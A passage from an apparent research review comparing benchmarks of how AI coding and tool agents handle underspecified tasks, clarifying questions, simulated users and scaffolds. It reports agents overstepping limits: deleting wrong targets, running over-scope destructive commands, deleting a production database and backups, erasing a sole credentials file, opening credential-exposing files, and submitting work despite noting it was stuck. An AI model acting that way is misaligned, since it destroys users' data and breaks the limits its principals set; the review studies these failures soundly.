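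In the third step, agents attempt each variant several times. A variant is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if some succeed but the attempts end differently, and benign if the agent reliably succeeds anyway. Pu and colleagues discard variants that have become a different but complete task. For example, "Find all users" is a clear request, even if the original task was to find only users aged 18 to 34.

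These trials are needed because the text alone doesn't reliably show whether an agent needs to ask about a missing detail. In a payroll task, the model removed the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings. The shortened text still names the attendance and salary files and asks for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column, so a competent assistant would hardly need to ask what to calculate.

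The final set has 285 variants, all made by deletion. MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use tools on real servers, supplied 100. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with office tasks, supplied 85, and SWE-bench Pro supplied 100. Of the variants, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 are divergent and 70 are benign.

### The user and the warning

In half of the comparison, the agent has an `ask_user` tool. GPT-4.1 plays the user by default, with a prompt that contains the complete task, the shortened version and a list of the removed values. On MCP-Atlas, the prompt also forbids guessing, so GPT-4.1 has to say it isn't sure when asked about anything outside the complete task.

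Pu and colleagues also add a few lines to the agent's system prompt. They tell the agent that an automatic grader will look for exact answers, warn it that "This task may be missing critical information", and point it to the tool, but they don't require it to ask. Because the lines are there to introduce the tool, the runs without the tool presumably lacked them. If so, the comparison measures the combined effect of a warning and a simulated user, as the one in Ambig-SWE did.

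### What asking recovered

LHAW's main score is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in three attempts. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 100% on the complete tasks. With two pieces removed it scored 38.7%, and the tool raised that by 41.9 points to 80.6%. With one piece removed it scored 60.5%, and the tool added 13.2 points. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more to contribute when two pieces were missing. A task with two gaps may also be easier to recognise as incomplete.

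Most of the benefit came from the outcome-critical variants, where Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70%. On the benign ones, GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85% with the tool, but the drop amounts to two variants.

The table gives each model's ask rate and the points it gained from having the tool.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22 |
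| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31 | 48%, +7.1 | no result |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1 |

Sonnet 4.5 asked questions in most runs on the first two benchmarks but in only 11% on SWE-bench Pro. This fits the suspicion that some models treat a GitHub issue as a job to finish without asking, but it doesn't prove it, because the scaffolds differed between the benchmarks and the software variants needed questions less. Sonnet solved 79% of those variants without the tool for asking questions. Gemini 3 Flash asked nothing on SWE-bench Pro, and neither a ban nor an absent user can explain that, since it had a user, the tool and a warning that information might be missing.

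### Too many questions and too few

Pu and colleagues also calculate gain per question, the points gained divided by the total number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points, but Sonnet asked 186 questions in 300 runs and GPT-5.2 asked about 480, so their gains per question were 0.17 and 0.07.

This ratio is useful for comparing two models on the same tasks, but it is a poor way to compare benchmarks because the gain is a percentage and the number of questions is a total across all tasks. A benchmark with twice as many tasks would give about half the ratio for the same behaviour. The highest value in the paper is 0.24, for Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany, from a gain of 4.8 percentage points, or about four of the 85 variants.

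A language model judged the MCP-Atlas transcripts. Among runs with questions, it rated GPT-5.2 as asking too much in 38% and too little in 21%, and Gemini 3 Flash as asking too much in 8% and too little in 31%. The problem it flagged most often in the wording was that agents put several questions into one message. A user might prefer that, since it interrupts them only once.

A smaller experiment comes close to testing a no-question instruction. Pu and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user on MCP-Atlas. Sonnet asked 266 questions when the prompt described someone waiting to answer them and added "Do not guess", 241 when it described someone busy with other work but available, and 124 when it described an executive whom Sonnet should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The score for partial progress rose by 23.8 points with the busy but available user and by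 16.7 with the executive, so the restriction cut the number of questions by about half and the gain by about seven points.

The simulated user was equally ready to answer in each case, so the description alone changed the agent's behaviour. The executive prompt still allowed important questions, and a complete ban would presumably have led the agent to ask even fewer questions. These results cover only one model on one benchmark.

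### Vague wording and deliberate selection

Vague wording caused more failures than deleted details. When Pu and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on three sets of variants of the office tasks, it solved 29.6% of those with deleted details, 27.5% of those with generic wording and 19.2% of those with vague wording. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume the wrong thing confidently, while a deletion may let it notice that something is missing. This is plausible, but the trials measured how often the agent succeeded, not how often it noticed the gap. If the explanation is right, the final 285 variants are easier than many real requests, because they contain only deletions.

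In another respect, the variants are unusually hard. Pu and colleagues chose the proportion of outcome-critical variants in advance, and a variant counts as outcome-critical only if agents fail it. This guaranteed a drop in scores, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how often ordinary requests cause failures. The team also selected the complete tasks. On MCP-Atlas, they kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had all solved, so each model's baseline is exactly 100%.

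The labels also depend on the model. Pu and colleagues write in their summary for Scale AI's website that the method gives "explicit guarantees about how missing information affects agent behavior", but Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the 31 outcome-critical variants from SWE-bench Pro without the tool. GPT-5.2 solved none of those 31 and all of the other 69 variants. This matches the definitions so exactly that the labels probably came from GPT-5.2's own runs.

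If so, GPT-5.2's score of 69% without the tool only reflects the mix of variants chosen. Some of its 22-point gain could also be luck, because a model that retries tasks chosen because it failed them will usually solve a few. But luck probably doesn't explain most of the gain. With the tool, GPT-5.2 again solved all of the other 69 variants, so its results seem fairly stable between runs.

### Dialogue-SWEBench

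*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, June 2026) replaces the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified with conversations. A language model turns the title of each issue into a short opening request and removes details that might let the agent avoid a conversation. King and Flanigan reviewed every request and changed 13% of them. The agent gets the code, the request and a tool for sending messages to the simulated user. The hidden tests are unchanged.

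Llama 3.3 70B plays the user. It has the full issue text but not the developers' comments, the fix or the tests, so it has less information than the simulated user in Ambig-SWE. Its instructions tell it to be brief, to volunteer nothing and to admit when it doesn't know something. It may leave some questions unanswered if the agent asks many at once. It can paste an error message from the issue, but it can't run code. Each simulated user has one of five personas.

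Before the agent sees a reply, the same model checks it for invented facts, claims to have run code, unrequested details and other violations, and rewrites it if necessary. Human annotators examined 120 conversations and found no faults in the simulated user's replies in 97.5% of them, compared with 82.5% when the check was off. The annotators looked for replies that contradicted the issue or broke the rules, so this result doesn't show that real users would answer the same way.

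King and Flanigan compared three agents that had the same tools. The first was ordinary OpenHands, and the second was the version from Ambig-SWE that is set up to ask the user questions. The third, their own design, first lists the facts it needs, such as the expected behaviour, and marks each one as unknown until it finds the answer. The table shows their resolve rates.

| Model | OpenHands | OpenHands set up to ask | List of unknowns |
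|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 34.3% | 54.2% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 54.6% | 58.0% |
| Devstral 2 Small | 26.8% | 42.2% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 23.2% | 25.4% | 32.3% |

Ordinary OpenHands rarely asked for information, although it had a user it could ask. It resolved 32.9% of issues on average, against 44.1% for the version set up to ask. Asking also saved steps and money. The agent with the list needed about 51 steps and $0.38 per issue, while ordinary OpenHands needed 61 steps and $0.48.

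To compare this with working alone, King and Flanigan took 50 of the issues and replied "the user is not available" to every message after the opening request. The resolve rate of their own agent fell from 68% to 40% with GPT-5-mini, from 58% to 44% with GPT-5, from 42% to 32% with Devstral and from 38% to 26% with Qwen. Ambig-SWE lacked this control, in which the prompt and the tool stay the same and only the answers disappear. The drops for the last three models were five to seven issues each, so their exact size is uncertain, but the rate fell with all four models. No condition gave the agents the full issue, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the missing information the conversations restored.

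In one conversation, the user wanted a function to accept either nothing or a set. The agent with the list proposed converting other collections into sets, which gave the user a specific solution to correct, and the user replied that the function should raise an error instead. The agent from Ambig-SWE also asked which types to accept, but it assumed that callers would pass a set.

Asking more questions didn't always help. On an issue that should take a programmer less than 15 minutes, GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions. GPT-5 sent a long list, and the user answered only two of them. One of the unanswered questions was about improper inputs. GPT-5 never asked it again and wrote code that ignored such inputs, but the user wanted an error. The failure was partly due to the simulated user being allowed to skip questions, though busy people also skip them.

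### Tasks that an agent can't solve without asking

*HiL-Bench* is stricter than LHAW in selecting tasks that agents fail. Trinh and colleagues accepted a task only if reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without a tool for asking questions. Each of the 300 tasks has three to five separate gaps, and the agent must fill all of them to pass.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks at least once in three attempts when it had all the information, and 39.3% when it had to ask for it. On the software tasks, it fell from 69.1% to 9.4%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 67.3% to 1.3%. These drops exaggerate how poorly the models asked, because they had to fill every gap to solve a task. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all four gaps in a four-gap task only about 14% of the time in a single attempt.

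Trinh and colleagues therefore also score the questions themselves. Recall is the share of gaps the agent asks about, precision is the share of its questions that address a gap, and Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives it an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Unlike a resolve rate, Ask-F1 penalises an agent for asking the user too many questions.

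The transcripts suggest that models fail to ask for different reasons. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and seldom noticed that anything was missing. In one category of Opus 4.6's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted anyway 45% of the time. Ambig-SWE did not rule out either explanation for Qwen.

*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, ICML 2026) tests agents on everyday tasks in nine simulated apps. It includes 516 tasks in which the request is underspecified, turns out to be impossible, needs the user's approval, or combines these problems. In one, the user asks the agent to attach a note about workouts to an email, but there are two such notes. The simulated user has a fixed list of questions and answers, and deflects any other question with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself".

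Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 48.6% of the tasks and asking all the necessary questions. GPT-5.5 completed 41.8%. It completed 78.1% when Chen and colleagues put all the answers in its prompt, and 12.8% when the user refused to tell it anything. Compared with that refusal, a cooperative user raised its completion rate less than half as much as having all the answers in the prompt did.

### Early and late answers

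These tests mostly measure whether an agent asks, but an answer can come too late to be useful. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) disabled the question tool in 84 LHAW variants and supplied the missing information at set points in the run. On MCP-Atlas, agents that were never told the goal solved 40% of the variants at least once in three attempts. Agents that learned the goal after 10% of the expected number of steps solved 78%, nearly as many as when they were given the complete task. Those that learned it after 30% solved 50%, and learning it after 70% made no difference.

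When the missing detail was an input, the score fell less as the answer came later, from 46% with an early answer to 36% with one at the halfway point, against 33% with no answer. An agent can often find a missing file by searching, but work towards the wrong goal is wasted. On SWE-bench Pro, a constraint that arrived after 90% of the steps still raised the score from 56% to 68%, so the claim in the paper's summary is too strong that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer.

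Agents can't ask everything at the start, because many gaps become visible only after some exploration. When Trinh and colleagues took away Opus 4.6's access to the database and its documentation, it found 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. The best time to ask about a goal is probably before the work begins, but a question about a threshold may have to wait until the agent reaches the column the threshold applies to.

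### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user replies at once and never gets annoyed, so asking 480 questions did not lower GPT-5.2's main score in LHAW. A simulated user can also have more information than a person would. LHAW's can give the color code #87CEEB when asked, but someone who asks a colleague for blue headers may not have an exact shade in mind.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared real and simulated users on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. They had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in 165 tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information up front, were politer and objected less when something went wrong. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of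 the GPT-4o simulator's. Zhou and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to coding, where users have different habits and knowledge.

The choice of simulator also affects an agent's score. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same agent solved 67.0% of τ-bench's shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A gap of nine points could reverse the ranking of two similar agents tested with different simulators. In AppWorld-UL, GPT-5.5's score varied by about five points across three simulators.

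Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated customers with real ones on 18 of the tasks. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with a simulator, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its success rate with the simulator had been 60%. Part of the first difference comes from choosing tasks with no successes, since new runs couldn't do worse. Averaged over all 18 tasks, the gap was small, at 45.2% with people and 50% with the simulator. But the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and one simulated user can't represent both groups.

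Depending on their instructions, simulated users can also be less helpful than people. In HiL-Bench, the simulated user replies with either the stored answer or the words "irrelevant question". A colleague would often work out what the agent needed from a slightly misdirected question and tell it. The strict rule makes scores easier to reproduce, but it probably lowers the scores of agents that ask sensible questions in an unexpected form.

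### The tool as a hint

An agent given a tool named `ask_user` has reason to suspect that the task is incomplete, and LHAW's prompt says so outright. Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on incomplete tasks from TheAgentCompany in which agents could choose whether to use such a tool. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of the sessions, Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In LHAW's runs on the same benchmark, the figures were 87%, 79% and 32%. The two studies used different selections of variants and may have worded their prompts differently, so it is unclear why the rates differ.

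A fair test of the warning would offer the same tool with and without it, on both complete and incomplete tasks. If the warning increased questions about complete tasks as much as about incomplete ones, it would only be making the agent ask more. LHAW's benign variants come closest to complete tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 asked less often on them than on the outcome-critical variants, whichever user the prompt described. It could apparently tell some harmless gaps from serious ones, but only after the prompt had told it to look for gaps.

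## The same underspecified tasks run under different scaffolds

The tests with simulated users mostly compared models, tasks or kinds of user, and few changed the scaffold. In October 2026, researchers at Tongji University and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, released *AM-Bench*, which runs the same incomplete tasks under four scaffolds. Its agents never get a reply to a question, so the benchmark measures how often each combination of model and scaffold asks questions and how well it performs when it has to guess.

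### Seven versions of each task

The researchers adapted 28 of the benchmark's 48 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and the other 20 from *Harness-Bench*, a collection of work tasks that Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) built for comparing scaffolds. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones. Like LHAW, *AM-Bench* sorts a task's information by its role: the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and tools to use) and the constraints (what the agent must leave alone). For each of these, one version makes the information ambiguous and another leaves it out. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the incomplete versions, and the researchers reviewed them.

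In one of the simpler tasks, the complete version instructs the agent to count the lines in a text file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal reads, "Pick a suitable summary of the workspace input file." The version with a missing goal contains the file's location and a list of things the agent must not open, but no instruction for what to do with the file.

Five models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and GLM-5.3) each ran under four scaffolds (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw). Each pairing attempted every version three times with a five-minute limit, for a total of 48 × 7 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 20,160 runs.

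The researchers score each run against the complete version of the task, whichever version the agent received. A run succeeds only if it meets the criteria for both completion and compliance. Completion means that the agent produced the required output and took the required steps. For the text file, it has to submit the number of lines. Compliance means that the agent broke none of the restrictions, such as a ban on tools that expose credentials, even if its version omitted them.

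An agent with no stated goal could write a thoughtful summary of the file's contents, or ask what the user wanted, and fail Completion either way. It passes only if it happens to count the lines. The required steps make Completion even stricter. In a task about website access logs, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed every check on the output, but the run failed because the agent had skipped a step that lists the available tools and had opened a preview dashboard. Some of the runs counted as failures below therefore produced acceptable work.

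### Results by type of gap

The table averages all 20 pairings of model and scaffold.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
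| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, agents rarely produced what the researchers intended, and their successes were mostly luck. A given model and scaffold succeeded at least once in three attempts on 23.8% of these tasks, but all three times on only 3.4%. On the complete versions, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%.

Runs with ambiguous context used the most tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), averaging about 181,000, compared with 107,000 for complete tasks. The extra work probably went into comparing possible sources. GLM-5.3 under Codex called irrelevant sources in 75% of its runs with ambiguous context and 1% of its runs on complete tasks. Success was still far lower when the context was ambiguous.

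When constraints were missing, agents finished the work as often as with the complete task, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded, because every agent that finished had also broken a rule. This result is less alarming than it looks, given what the agents were told. In one task, the agent has to find three slots for a customer review and draft the invitation. The complete version forbids it to open protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that the packets expose credentials and are not needed. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and the warnings and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", so an agent that follows the instructions opens the packet and fails.

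The drafting instructions allowed this kind of encouragement in any task. The 0% therefore partly measures whether agents obey a misleading request, and is weak evidence about what they do when a user forgets to mention a limit. The version with ambiguous constraints is a fairer test because it keeps a general ban on secret material while describing the restricted tools as relevant to the job. Agents complied in slightly under half of those runs.

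### Rankings that change with the task

In the next table, Success on incomplete tasks and the ask rate are averages over the six incomplete versions.

| Model or scaffold | Success, complete | Success, incomplete | Ask rate, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% | 15.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% | 15.0% |
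| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% | 18.2% |
| Codex | 81.0% | 22.2% | 10.7% |
| NanoBot | 79.9% | 16.2% | 9.5% |
| NullClaw | 76.1% | 19.9% | 26.6% |
| OpenClaw | 69.2% | 20.7% | 8.5% |

The two GPT models led on complete tasks and came fourth and fifth on incomplete ones. Luna beat DeepSeek-V4 Flash by only three runs out of 576 on complete tasks, but Flash succeeded nearly twice as often when information was missing or unclear. A company that chose between them using a test with complete instructions would not have seen this difference.

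It is harder to say what Flash is better at. On tasks with a gap in the goal or context, Success mostly measures whether a model's guesses match what the researchers intended. Asking questions doesn't explain the GPT models' low scores, because Luna asked less often than any other model. The time limit also affected the ranking. DeepSeek-V4 Pro ran out of time in 17.5% of the incomplete runs and Flash in only 0.3%, so Pro might have caught up with Flash with more time.

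The best scaffold depended on the model. NanoBot had the lowest average score on incomplete tasks, but it produced both the highest individual score, 30.6% with GLM-5.3, and the lowest, 4.9% with Luna. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised DeepSeek-V4 Pro's score by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. A scaffold's average across models would be a poor guide for someone who has already chosen a model.

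### How often agents asked under each scaffold

GPT-5.5 read the run records and labeled the runs in which the agent explicitly asked for information or permission. The researchers audited the labels. Agents asked in 26.6% of the incomplete runs under NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three scaffolds.

Three of the models produced nearly all of the difference. Under NullClaw, DeepSeek-V4 Pro asked in 47% of runs, Flash in 33% and GLM-5.3 in 32%, compared with 3% to 13% under the other scaffolds. The GPT models asked in only about 10% of runs even under NullClaw, and Sol asked most often under OpenClaw, at 19%. So NullClaw's effect on the ask rate depends on the model.

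Some of the extra questions were unnecessary. On complete tasks, agents under NullClaw asked questions 6.3 percentage points more often than agents under the other scaffolds. On incomplete tasks they asked 17.0 points more often, so most of that difference depends on the missing details.

*AM-Bench* reports that ask rates varied more across scaffolds than across models, but this depends on one of its four scaffolds, NullClaw. Without NullClaw, the scaffold averages are within about two percentage points of each other, while the model averages range from about 6% for Luna to 14% for Sol.

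Agents asked about some gaps much more often than about others. The table gives the ask rate for each incomplete version and the researchers' estimate of what Success would have been if someone had answered.

| Version | Ask rate | Success | Estimated Success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
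| Context missing | 15.6% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked more than twice as many questions when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. This supports Pu and colleagues' suspicion that agents notice missing information more easily than vague wording, and it is more direct evidence than LHAW's success rates. The pattern was weaker for context, and for constraints, agents asked slightly less when the information was missing than when it was ambiguous.

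### What answers might have gained

For each run, the researchers calculate

(1 − C) × J + C × F

C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't. J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. F is the average Success of the same model and scaffold across three runs on the complete version of the task. A run without a question therefore gets J, its actual result, and a run with a question gets F, the result the agent would probably have achieved with complete information.

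Out of every 100 runs with a missing goal, the agent succeeded in 12.5. It asked a question in 31.8 runs, about 1.5 of which succeeded anyway, so the 68.2 runs without a question contributed 11.0 successes. The agents that asked succeeded about 80.3% of the time on the complete versions of the same tasks. Replacing the results of the 31.8 runs with that success rate gives 31.8 × 0.803 = 25.5 successes, for a total of 36.5. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 36.6%.

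Codex scores higher than NullClaw on incomplete tasks (22.2% to 19.9%), but with credit for questions, NullClaw's estimated score is higher (36.0% to 29.6%).

Even when the goal was missing, asking questions fixed only 37% of the failures that complete information would have fixed. The figure was 4% when constraints were missing.

The method counts every question as fully answered, so an agent that asks only where to save a file gets credit as if the user had also explained the goal. It also doesn't penalize the agent for rules it broke before asking, or count the time and tokens spent on the exchange. GPT-5.5's results with a simulated user in AppWorld-UL suggest that actual exchanges tend to recover less.

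The estimate could also be too low, because it keeps the ask rate from runs where nobody replied. Agents with a question tool, or a prompt that mentioned a user, might have asked more often and gained more. The figures are best read as a generous estimate of how much the questions these agents did ask would have helped, and they give little indication of how much better the agents could do if they asked more.

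### Why this doesn't isolate the no-question instruction

The study doesn't show whether NullClaw permits questions and the other scaffolds discourage them, because the settings it lists for each scaffold cover permissions, networking, memory and sessions, but not what the prompts say about asking. Codex ran in its non-interactive mode with approvals and the sandbox switched off. NullClaw ran with its memory disabled, and it confined the agent to the workspace and allowed it only certain commands. Those limits might have led agents to ask for permission more often, even without any instruction about questions.

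The scaffolds' prompts also cover many other things. According to OpenClaw's documentation, its system prompt includes guidance on delegating work to other agents, rules for using a planning tool and advisory safety text. In one setting, the main agent's instructions are to act as a coordinator and delegate anything more involved than a direct reply. That agent might ask fewer questions because it has given the task to another agent.

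Scaffolds can change results greatly even when the task leaves no details out. Yao and colleagues compared seven scaffolds on 300 tasks with stated deliverables, letting each keep its own prompts, tools, context management and error recovery. On the general tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 out of 100 under OpenCode and 25.9 under Goose. The researchers traced some of Qwen's failures to its choice of tools and to not finishing the work after it regained access to a tool. No scaffold was best for all ten models. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of one sentence forbidding questions.

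To measure the effect of that sentence, an experiment would have to keep the scaffold fixed and add or remove the sentence, as Liu and Han did with GPT-5.4 on BFCL. *AM-Bench* does show that anyone reporting a model's ask rate should name the scaffold. DeepSeek-V4 Pro asked questions in 47% of the incomplete runs under NullClaw and 3% under OpenClaw, so neither rate describes the model alone.

### Guesses about which thing to change

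*Coding Agents Are Guessing*, from July 2026, studies tasks where a wrong guess can destroy something, whereas in most of the tasks so far it produces a useless file or a failed test. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks are deleting old project branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The paper cites a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test environment deleted the production database and its backups.

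The researchers wrote 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behaviour of a real tool. Within a family, the files and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the request changes. It varies in three ways:

- Intent clarity has four levels, from a fully stated action to a request stripped of its context.
- Target certainty also has four levels. At the clearest, the request names one object exactly. At the vaguer levels it uses phrases like "the old one" that fit several.
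- Blast radius, meaning how far the damage from a mistake would spread, has two levels. The request places the operation either on a contained system or on a shared or production system.

Combining these gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 requests per family and 2,208 in all. The agents could act without confirmation, and software compared the state of the environment before and after each run. A wrong target means the agent changed something other than the intended object. An over-scope action goes further than the task required, for example by using a broader or more destructive command. A run can involve both. A safe success makes only the intended change.

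| Scaffold and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Over-scope | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 38.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 1.7% |

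The paper's summary states that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary, counting only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, including those where the agent asked or stopped, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The second range better shows how often a vague request leads to damage, and it is still high for operations that may be impossible to undo.

DeepSeek-V4 had the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked questions. It would rank first on a benchmark that counted only successes, but it would lose that place under any substantial penalty for changing the wrong thing.

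An unclear target did by far the most harm. When the request named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes. When the target was vaguest, that share fell to 8.6%, and agents acted on a wrong target in 75.1% of such runs. Unclear intent lowered safe successes less, from 50.9% to 29.4%, because an agent that knows which object is meant can often work out what to do with it.

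Blast radius made almost no difference to whether agents acted: they did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems. The people Tsvilodub and colleagues studied were readier to ask when a mistake would be more serious, and agents should be too. However, the comparison has only two levels, and it depends on the agents treating a simulated production system as real.

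Only one intended action per task counts as correct. When several objects fit the description equally well, even a sensible guess will usually be wrong, and a defensible action may occasionally be marked wrong. But in these cases the agent could see the candidates and still chose one without checking, and it is fair to count that against it if the action can't be undone.

### When the extra questions replaced safe work

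Two of the models ran under two scaffolds each. Claude Haiku 4.5 often asked questions under both. Codex-5.1-mini asked about a third as often under OpenCode as under Codex. Under OpenCode, it also more often stopped after an analysis or a dry run without saying what it needed.

The paper conjectures that Codex makes asking questions easier by offering a dedicated tool for it, and recommends choosing scaffolds with such a tool. There is reason to doubt the conjecture. Codex blocked its question tool in most modes for at least part of 2026, so the model may have been asking in ordinary messages. The two scaffolds also differ in their prompts and in many other ways.

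The additional questions didn't reduce the violations either. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in 32.6% of runs under Codex and 32.2% under OpenCode, while its safe successes fell from 25.3% to 15.5%. Overall, the questions replaced safe successes and silent stops. The totals don't show which individual runs changed, and many of the questions would presumably have led to safe successes if someone had answered them. But a scaffold that makes an agent ask more often doesn't necessarily make it ask when it would otherwise do damage.

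### Limits that nobody mentioned

Agents asked more as the target became less certain, but they did not respond the same way to the other kinds of vagueness. For Haiku under Claude Code, the ask rate rose from 30% to 63% as the intent became less clear, then fell to 50% at the vaguest level. The rate was only slightly higher for shared systems (47%) than for contained ones (42%).

The researchers' explanation is that a missing target is easy to ask about. An agent that sees four branches can ask which one the user means. When the intent is very vague, the agent has nothing specific to ask about. A large blast radius is a reason for caution, but there is no missing fact for the user to supply.

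This also accounts for the low ask rate in *AM-Bench* when constraints are missing. A task with a missing constraint still looks complete because it has a goal, inputs and a tool for submitting the result. The agent can finish it, as it did in 77.5% of runs, and would ask about the constraint only if it suspected there was one. A missing goal, by contrast, is hard to overlook because the agent can't proceed sensibly without it.

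*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps to state the limit. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some obvious rubbish and a file named `.env.old`, which holds the only copy of some production credentials. A careful agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything.

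Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios under Claude Code with and without a passage stating what the agent was allowed to do, changing nothing else. Removing the passage raised the share of runs with an unauthorised action from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. The full benchmark of 500 scenarios also varied the wording, the files and the distractions. In that benchmark, the difference between no stated limit and an explicit one was only about three points for the two models with published figures, and could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues treat the result from the 76 scenarios as an upper bound from a sensitive set. Stating the limit probably helps, but how much depends heavily on the task.

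The scaffold made a larger difference. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, agents took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs under Claude Code, 10.4% under Gemini CLI, 5.4% under Codex and 1.1% under OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rate to its asking before it continues. Agents under OpenHands also completed slightly more of the tasks than agents under Claude Code, so the low rate wasn't just a result of doing less. As in *AM-Bench*, though, everything else about the scaffold changed too. The exact rates are also uncertain because the automatic scoring was somewhat too strict. Human reviewers rejected 6 of the 25 violations it had flagged in a sample.

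*SNARE* (2026) extends this work to 20 pairings of scaffold and model and finds unauthorised actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. Its method searches for scenarios that provoke such behaviour, so the rate for ordinary requests is probably lower.

Users often expect an agent to discover unstated limits by checking. If someone asks for old documents to be deleted to free up space, they assume that the agent will spare files with no backup, and it can check which files have one. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 such scenarios on a simulated phone, where the agent could not ask the user questions. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the unstated requirements in 48.3% of them. They kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed, which lowers the scores. They also examined 156 partly successful runs in which the agent could have discovered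 the requirement. A common fault was acting on what it saw at the start without checking the calendar, the backups or the existing settings.

Removing a no-question instruction would do little to prevent failures where the agent doesn't look for a limit, since it wouldn't ask about one anyway. Removing the instruction might help more with missing goals and uncertain targets, which agents already ask about fairly often without expecting a reply.

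## How often agents ask in real use

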